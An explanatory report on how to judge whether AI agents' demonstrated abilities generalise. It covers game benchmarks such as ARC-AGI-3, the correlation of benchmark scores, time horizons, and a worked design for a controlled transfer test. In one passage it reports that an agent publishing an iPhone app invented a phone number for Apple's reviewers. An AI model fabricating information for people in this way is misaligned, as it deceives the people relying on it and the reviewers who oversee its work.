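Failing to investigate was also the main problem in a more controlled test from about the same time. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach asked agents to build structures from cubes with a simulated robot arm. Their benchmark, BuilderBench, has more than 50 such tasks. Agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard ones, even when they could carry a summary of what they had learned from one attempt to the next.

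One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, forming a T. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of gravity of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower cube, 2 centimetres from the lower cube's middle, and the slightest push tips the upper cube off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves the problem because its corners then reach 2.8 centimetres from its middle, so it supports both centres of gravity.

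Opus noticed that the first upper cube kept sliding off. It guessed that the two upper cubes would steady each other if it placed both, and went on trying to stack them the same way. Ghugare and colleagues found that, across the hard tasks, agents nearly always took the action they expected to succeed immediately and hardly ever acted just to learn something.

Text coordinates are an awkward way to think about blocks, and this might explain some of the failures. Ghugare and colleagues reply that the agents solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes. But the researchers gave the Opus agent only three attempts at each task, and compared its behaviour with how they thought people would act, without testing any people.

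### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a test ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Scores rose very quickly.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Scaffold using the provider's own settings |
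|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | Not given |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

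OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which also gives the July score, explains much of the difference between the last two columns. The standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. As the record grew, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

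OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the tester requested. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, and the best of those runs also cost less.

The standard score still measures something useful. The scaffold used for it lets a model write notes to itself and gives it all the information it needs, so a model that kept excellent notes could do well. ARC Prize uses this scaffold to compare models under equal conditions, and now reports both scores. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepts different settings for different companies as long as ARC Prize reports them and the cost.

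Comparisons with people also need care, because a score of 100% is better than a typical person's. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, leaving out people who gave up. From ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Sol's 13.3% looked far below human ability, while its 38.3% was fairly close to that average. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

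Other researchers raised scores by changing how the agent investigated. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. The figure is somewhat inflated, because whenever Opus scored below 80 on a game, Fable played it too and the researchers kept the better score. But they did not change the models, so models released by July could already do much more than the standard scores suggested.

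Frieder (2026) scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open-source model running on a single graphics card, as reported in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The agents tested guesses with short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. The agents playing Slay the Spire 2 had not done this. Frieder also used additional training, though not on the test games, and attributes the result to a combination of many choices.

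### How far success at games reaches

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that AI's success at games has always been narrower than it looks. Systems that learn one game through millions of simulated rounds can become superhuman at it, then fail when someone changes the colours or moves objects on the screen. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at famous ones often depend on scaffolds built for those games.

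Togelius and colleagues view programming as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback from tests, one that developers have trained models on heavily. If they are right, an agent that builds a good card game has shown skill at programming and perhaps little else. They would be more impressed by a system that could learn any new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours.

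The 2026 results have made part of this argument out of date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do well on games they have never seen, using the same scaffold for every game. But these games are small and turn-based, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, found Astra's result impressive but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. Large commercial video games that require fast reactions would be a much harder test, and closer to the one Togelius and colleagues propose.

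### Specialised professional software

Clinics, laboratories and engineering firms use programs that most people never see. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), the reported scores of several models are above human level on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test of tasks on an ordinary Linux desktop. These scores are weak evidence that the models could operate a hospital's records system.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes tests that come closer to measuring how agents handle unfamiliar tools. MedCUA-Bench recreates clinical software from real manuals and open-source systems, and checks whether the agent finished the task and worked safely. LabOSBench simulates eight scientific instruments. CADWorld sets long design-software tasks that require exact positioning. Since many manuals are public, a model's training data may include a good deal about a program it has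 never operated.

Some of these tests can help show why an agent fails. ScreenSpot-Pro measures only whether a model can find the right place on a crowded professional screen. Another test has agents do matching tasks on screen and through typed commands. An agent that succeeds with commands but fails on the screen probably understands the job and has trouble with the interface. MedCUA-Bench tests overall goals and individual steps separately. An agent that manages only the steps can use the software but may not know how the work is done. Most people new to the software would have the same problem, so testers need to compare agents with trained users as well as beginners.

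### Poor set-up or missing ability

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the test failed to elicit it, and these two explanations predict different results if the same model is retested.

| Low score | If the set-up was at fault | If the ability was missing | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | The score rises sharply when the model keeps its reasoning | The score stays low | It nearly tripled on the public games |
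| No learning in EBR-bench | The same models learn with better tools or settings | They don't learn under any settings | Settings changed scores, but clear learning came with newer models |
| The sandworm fight | With clean notes, Opus plays the escape cards | It lets the countdown run out again, even after dying once | No repeat reported |
| The T of three cubes | With pictures or more attempts, the agent turns the lower cube | It keeps stacking the same way | No repeat reported |

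The explanations can overlap, as they probably did in EBR-bench. An outside audit that Epoch AI commissioned in July found that the arrangements for notes and compaction weakened the test, and that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Epoch AI's approach is probably better for someone who plans to use an agent as it comes, while the auditors' is better for someone trying to find the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it is dangerous.

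The kind of help an agent gets also matters. Keeping its reasoning, or telling it to test its guesses, helps with any game without revealing anything about a particular one. But a guide that names the best deck supplies part of the answer. An agent that improves only with the guide has shown that it can follow advice about the game, but not that it could have worked out that advice itself.

Human beginners do badly at some of these games too. Learning the rules of Earthborne Rangers takes a couple of hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. An agent's poor first game is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability that people have. Failing to improve over the next 29 games is stronger evidence, provided that people given the same practice do improve.

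Epoch AI thinks that focused training could plausibly improve agents' play at Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies haven't made it a priority. People also need practice, so an ability that comes from training is no less real. But training on Earthborne Rangers itself would make it a familiar game, and a high score would then be little evidence of how the agent handles something new. If training on many other games raised scores on games that the developers had never seen, the agent would have become more general, at least within games.

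## How far success on one task predicts success on others

Someone who sees an agent build a good card game has some reason to expect it to do well at other work, because abilities go together to a surprising degree in the models researchers have tested. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

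So a model that beats another at programming will probably beat it at mathematics too. Whether this helps the clinic owner depends on what these correlations measure.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that one general ability lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis is a family of methods that developed from this idea. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, then puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. The next step is to find one number for each test-taker, and one weight for each test, that come as close as possible to reproducing the table:

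rescaled score ≈ weight of the test × number for the test-taker

That number is the first factor. If it reproduces most of the differences in the table, a single ability could account for them. The remaining differences may reflect a second factor, such as being better with words than with pictures, or they may be noise. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, also includes variation specific to one test.

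*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The share is usually higher for AI models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% for 591 models.

These figures don't compare AIs and people fairly, though they seem to support those who expected an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Krakauer's models range from Llama 2 to o1-preview, and models improved at almost everything between those two releases. A group of people ranging from young children to adults would probably show a very strong general factor too.

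### One ability or eight

Epoch AI publishes a general score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula is much like the ability model that people apply to one another, except that its difficulty estimates come from AI models' results.

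Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

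Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the index's data. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague of the author recognised as Claude's.

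The index can also mislead about individual models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and summarized the results with eight factors, with labels such as "long-document comprehension". They chose eight partly because they required the factors to account for 85% of the variation in the results. Two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had very different profiles across the eight factors.

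This conflicts less with the idea of one general ability than it seems to, because Maimon and colleagues used a version of factor analysis that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which spreads a strong general ability over several of them. The labels may also be a poor guide to what the factors measure. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, was one of the top two on the factor labelled "graduate-level reasoning", ahead of much larger models. The factors also fit newer models less well. When the researchers derived them from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct models' scores, the errors were three to four times as large for newer models as for the earlier ones.

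*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general ability. It used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", covering professional tasks, command-line work, tool use and banking procedures. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

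Zhu then ran two tests, which disagreed. In the structural test, Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, then checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because no factor after the first was larger than random data would produce. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, so one overall score misses some information that helps predict performance.

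Zhu's explanation is that a second factor has to be large to pass the structural test, while the prediction test can detect even a slight improvement. The result doesn't show a special ability for paid work, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other benchmarks, and their advantage reversed under another family of prediction methods, which fitted less well. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the 77% doesn't measure how well exam-style scores alone would predict performance at work.

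Differences in release date probably strengthen all these correlations because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, removing the effect of release date lowered the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no drop. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. This might reflect specialisation, but the later group contained only four models. A buyer choosing among this month's leading models should expect one benchmark to predict another less well than these correlations suggest.

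### Better models can still be uneven

A model can be better at some kinds of task than others even if scores on them are perfectly correlated across models. This invented example shows the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed, for four kinds of task.

| Model | Fixing bugs | Answering medical questions | Summarising letters | Reading a photographed appointment book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
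| Small | 40 | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 60 | 70 | 75 | 15 |
| Large | 80 | 90 | 90 | 25 |

Every pair of tasks has a correlation of exactly 1. After the analyst subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread, all four columns become −1, 0 and 1, so one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet the large model fails at reading the appointment book three quarters of the time. This weakness doesn't show up in the analysis because the first step removes the differences in average score between tasks.

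Factor analysis of this kind compares models with one another, so the clinic owner could use it to correctly choose the large model for any of the four jobs. But someone who watches a model perform usually wants to know how that model will do on a different task, which also depends on how hard that task is for AI models. The Capabilities Index accounts for this by giving each benchmark its own difficulty. That difficulty can be estimated only after several models have attempted the benchmark, and nobody has estimated how hard the clinic's booking system is.

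Real models can be uneven in the same way. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The models had a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text. Eleven people, who had no such record, averaged 0.90 across all versions. Over three identical runs of an easy picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

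Whether a general factor predicts performance on an entirely new task depends on why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on a task that no developer had trained for, a model with higher benchmark scores should do better in the deep world and might not in the contingent one.

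Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the rapid improvement on unfamiliar games during 2026 suggests that some ability carries over, at least between games. Abilities may well carry over to similar tasks, and carry over less as tasks become less alike.

### Time horizons

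METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is another single number that people often read as a measure of general ability. Ho and colleagues found that their scores for general capability accounted for 85% of the variation in models' time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. But a model has a different time horizon for each kind of task, just as the large model in the table has a different score in each column.

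In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon measure's main authors, published a clarification for METR (2026) because people were drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The original measurements used mostly software and research tasks. Time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's main tasks, so if the same ratio applied, its time horizon for visual computer use would be about three to seven minutes.

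The main figure for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for that long, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A user can't safely hand over every shorter task either, because the model fails half the tasks at that length and some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six to seven months.

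Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's measure is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work hard, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. To get human times, METR timed about three people per task, mostly recruited through its employees' professional networks, and paid them by the hour with bonuses for success and speed. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR used.

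Witkin's evidence is a good reason not to treat a five-hour time horizon as five hours of an expert's work. It is less of a problem for comparisons between models, which are all tested on the same tasks and measured against the same human times. Witkin replies that the errors may differ between short and long tasks, which would distort the trend. Kwa argues that this would hardly change the doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, but concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. So the trend is good evidence of rapid progress on software tasks, but weak evidence about how soon an agent could run a clinic's front desk.

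A time horizon is also a poor guide to success on any single task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data and concluded that METR's time horizons for 80% success are about ten times too high, because METR's method ignores how much tasks vary in difficulty.

### A weakness that disappeared

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The revision means the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. From the 2025 score alone, an observer could easily have concluded that language models can do textbook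 mathematics but not research mathematics.

The S-shaped curve in the Capabilities Index helps explain how a weakness can disappear so quickly. If α(*C* − *D*) rises from −4.5 to 3 in equal steps of 1.5, the expected scores are 1%, 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%, so steady progress barely changes the score at first and then raises it sharply. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues still ranked Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks, well beyond the best models. But they warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because scores near zero give little information about how far models are from succeeding.

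Poor vision has been a longer-lasting weakness. It held models back in METR's computer tasks and in the box test, and most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 still involved visual perception. A list of what models do well and badly therefore describes particular models at a particular time. If the clinic owner rejected an agent in 2025 because it misread a photographed appointment book, it is worth testing a current model on the same book.

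## How to test whether a demonstrated ability transfers

The tests that changed a familiar task used short questions, while the reports on agents' software projects mostly describe one finished result. A tester can combine the two approaches by asking an agent to rebuild the same project under different rules.

This invented test uses the two-player card game that impressed the clinic owner. A tester gives the agent ten requests that each change one rule of the game, and ten reworded requests that keep the rules the same. The agent attempts each request five times. The tester does most of the work before the first run, because several of the precautions are worthless if taken after seeing the results.

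### Write down the claim

"The agent can build software" is too vague to test because people could disagree about whether a given result supports it. A tester can write a more specific claim: "From a page of written rules, this agent can build a working two-player card game, even when one of the rules is unusual." This claim doesn't cover whether the game is fun or whether another programmer could maintain it. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a 27-question form for recording such details, including what an evaluation leaves out.

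Construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence about the ability the tester wants to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 expert reviewers. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the official one. A model could lose marks because it misread the story or made an arithmetic error, even if its reasoning was sound.

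About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% had evidence of construct validity, 32.4% had a human baseline, and 16.0% had statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The benchmarks also date from 2024 or earlier, before most of today's agent tests.

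In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's score reflects its ability and whether that ability carries over to real use. They examined τ-bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline passengers, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. For example, some official answers broke the airline's policy. Without those 25 tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. They began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. But Rabanser and colleagues report that another group had also found errors, in 24 of the 50 tasks.

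Even a correct score can be a poor guide to real use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the corrected tasks, but persistent passengers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### List what the agent was given

For the original card game, the tester needs to know what specification and tests the agent had, whether it could see a similar program, what help people gave it, and how many attempts the developer discarded before choosing which game to show.

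*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. Suppose one rule change gives a player a second turn after a queen, and the agent's folder contains a finished game with that rule. The agent could pass by copying that game, so a pass wouldn't show that the agent can work out what a new rule requires.

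Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give an example of a useful record in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but the paper also reports facts that someone who downloaded the app would not see. A person had to step in once when the agent lost track of some login details. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

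Kapoor and colleagues recommend trial runs before the real test. The tester should report these runs too, because a failed trial that leads to better instructions is also a discarded attempt.

### Choose the changes before seeing any results

The tester writes a long list of possible rule changes and draws ten at random. The results are then evidence about the whole list, whereas ten hand-picked changes might be unusually easy or hard. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling for any of their questions.

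The list should cover different parts of the game and include some strange rules. Many published card games have a card that gives a player another turn, so an agent might build that version from memory. It is less likely to have seen a game in which players start each round with one fewer card for every round they have won.

The tester also decides in advance what counts as a pass. A run passes if the finished game works and follows every rule in the request, and a request passes if at least four of its five runs do. Suppose an agent can handle 21 of 30 possible changes. Someone who tried all 30 first could truthfully report ten passes in a row, or nine failures in a row, depending on the point they wanted to make. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of freedom among the main threats to statistical conclusions. Its guidelines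 are for experiments that give only some people access to AI, but the same problem arises here.

### Add controls

A control is a comparison that helps rule out other explanations for a result. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* shows why controls are needed through the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. A developer who restarts an agent whenever its game looks wrong gives it similar help, so nobody should step in during test runs.

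In the card-game test, each changed request has a control of about the same length that mentions the same part of the game but keeps the original rule.

| Part of the game | Changed request | Reworded control |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | "After a queen, the same player plays again." | "After a queen, as after any card, the other player plays." |
| Dealing | "Deal seven cards, minus one for each round the player has won." | "Deal seven cards, however many rounds the player has won." |
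| Winning | "When the deck runs out, the player with more cards wins." | "When the deck runs out, the player with fewer cards wins." |

Without the controls, the tester might blame a new rule for failures that any rewording would have caused. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, although most coped well when the researchers made tools fail.

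The tester also runs the exact original request five times in the original scaffold to check that the demonstration can be repeated. That makes 105 runs in total, which would cost $630 if each cost $6, as Jurkovic's simplified Balatro did.

### Repeat the runs

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 set-ups through SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

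A few successes leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's success rate. A 95% lower bound is the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the agent succeeds in all *n* independent tries, the bound is the rate at which this would happen 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Result | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
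| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A single successful demonstration, even one that wasn't cherry-picked, is compatible with an agent that fails 95% of the time. It takes 59 successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time.

Many researchers calculate the margin of error as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tries. This formula doesn't work when every try succeeds, because *p* is then 1 and the margin is zero, so a single success would seem to prove that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is unreliable for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They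 recommend other methods that are just as easy to calculate.

Users often need several successes in a row. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of *k* successes in a row is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row, and a 59% chance of five. This is why the tester asks for four passes out of five, a standard that a 90% agent meets 92% of the time and a 50% agent meets only 19% of the time.

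### Why the sample is ten changes, not fifty runs

The agent makes 50 runs on changed rules, but they cover only ten changes, with five runs on each. Suppose the agent always succeeds with some rules and always fails with others. Then the last four runs on each change add no information. The tester wants to know what share of the rule changes on the long list the agent can handle. If all 50 runs succeeded, treating them as independent would give a lower bound of 94% on that share. Because the tester has tried only ten changes, the correct lower bound is 74%.

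Real agents are fairly close to this extreme. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2, running in one scaffold, solved 63.5% of problems on a single attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 10% of them five times in a row. It solved 49.1% of them five times in a row, so it must have solved many problems almost every time and others hardly ever.

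The effect on a test's precision depends on how much results vary between tasks (*B*) and between runs of the same task (*W*). With *T* tasks and *R* runs of each,

variance of the average score = *B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *R*)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured both quantities for an agent based on Claude Sonnet, scored from 0 to 1, and found that *B* was 0.143 and *W* was 0.040. If the card-game agent varied in the same way, the typical error in its estimated success rate would be as follows.

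| Design | Total runs | Typical error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 changes, 1 run each | 10 | 13.5 percentage points |
| 10 changes, 5 runs each | 50 | 12.3 percentage points |
| 50 changes, 1 run each | 50 | 6.0 percentage points |

Running each change five times instead of once barely improves the estimate, while using 50 different changes cuts the error by more than half.

Repeating runs is still worthwhile, because single runs can't show whether an agent that passed five of ten changes would always pass the same five or would pass each one half the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves a related point, that with one run per task, a valid margin of error may have to stay wide even when the estimate is exactly right. Testers limited to 50 runs have to choose between testing more rules and measuring how reliably the agent handles each one.

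Testers should calculate the margin of error by treating tasks, rather than individual runs, as independent samples. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, did this by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, and keeping all five runs of each. Treating the runs as independent would have made the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. For benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

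### Compare each change with its control

Each changed request has its own control, so the tester can compare the two. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise compares an agent's results on each task under different conditions.

Suppose the agent succeeds less often with the changed rule than with its control in nine of the ten pairs, and more often in the tenth. If changing the rules really made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 11 have at least nine heads and another 11 have at least nine tails. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is

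*p* = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02

This is a two-sided sign test. It counts only which version did better in each pair, and it allows for a difference in either direction. A *p* of 0.02 is reasonable evidence that the rule changes hurt the agent's performance, but it would not meet the threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines for randomised trials set for new causal claims. A result of ten pairs out of ten would meet that threshold, with a *p* of 0.002.

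The test ignores the size of the difference. A drop from five successes to four counts the same as a drop from five to none, so the tester should also report the average drop. The test also leaves out tied pairs, so if six pairs are tied and the changed version does worse in the other four, *p* is 0.125, which is weak evidence of any difference.

A test with ten pairs can also easily miss a real effect. If the agent does worse on 80% of all rule changes, the tester would see it do worse in nine or more of the ten pairs only 38% of the time. So a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the agent copes equally well with new rules.

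### Have fresh experts inspect the games

Automatic tests can check whether the right player moves after a queen, but the tester also needs experts to look for faults the tests miss. Having them play all 105 games would take too long, so the tester picks one run at random from each of the 20 requests. Two programmers, neither of whom had any part in the demonstration or the test, separately play each selected game and look through its code. The tester gives them the rules for each game without telling them which rules are new.

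They should also look at the record of the agent's work, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend, because a working game may be a copy of something the agent found online.

If the reviewers often disagree, their verdicts are weak evidence. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve almost everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

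Suppose each reviewer approves 18 of the 20 games, and they give the same verdict on 18. Their agreement is 90%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a closely related scale for ratings used to decide whether to deploy an agent. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, though Caban didn't choose the papers at random.

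### Four possible results

The table shows four results the tester might get, counting a request as passed if at least four of its five runs succeed.

| Result | Changed requests passed | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the controls pass | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Both fail | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Mixed | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If both pass, the agent can probably build this card game under most rule changes like those on the list. This result is much stronger evidence than the original video, but it concerns only one card game.

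If only the controls pass, the agent can build the familiar game from a new description but usually can't adapt it. This suggests its first success depended on having seen similar games. But the new rules might be harder to program, or the agent might have misunderstood them. The tester can check whether it understood the rules by describing a situation in the game and asking the agent whose turn is next.

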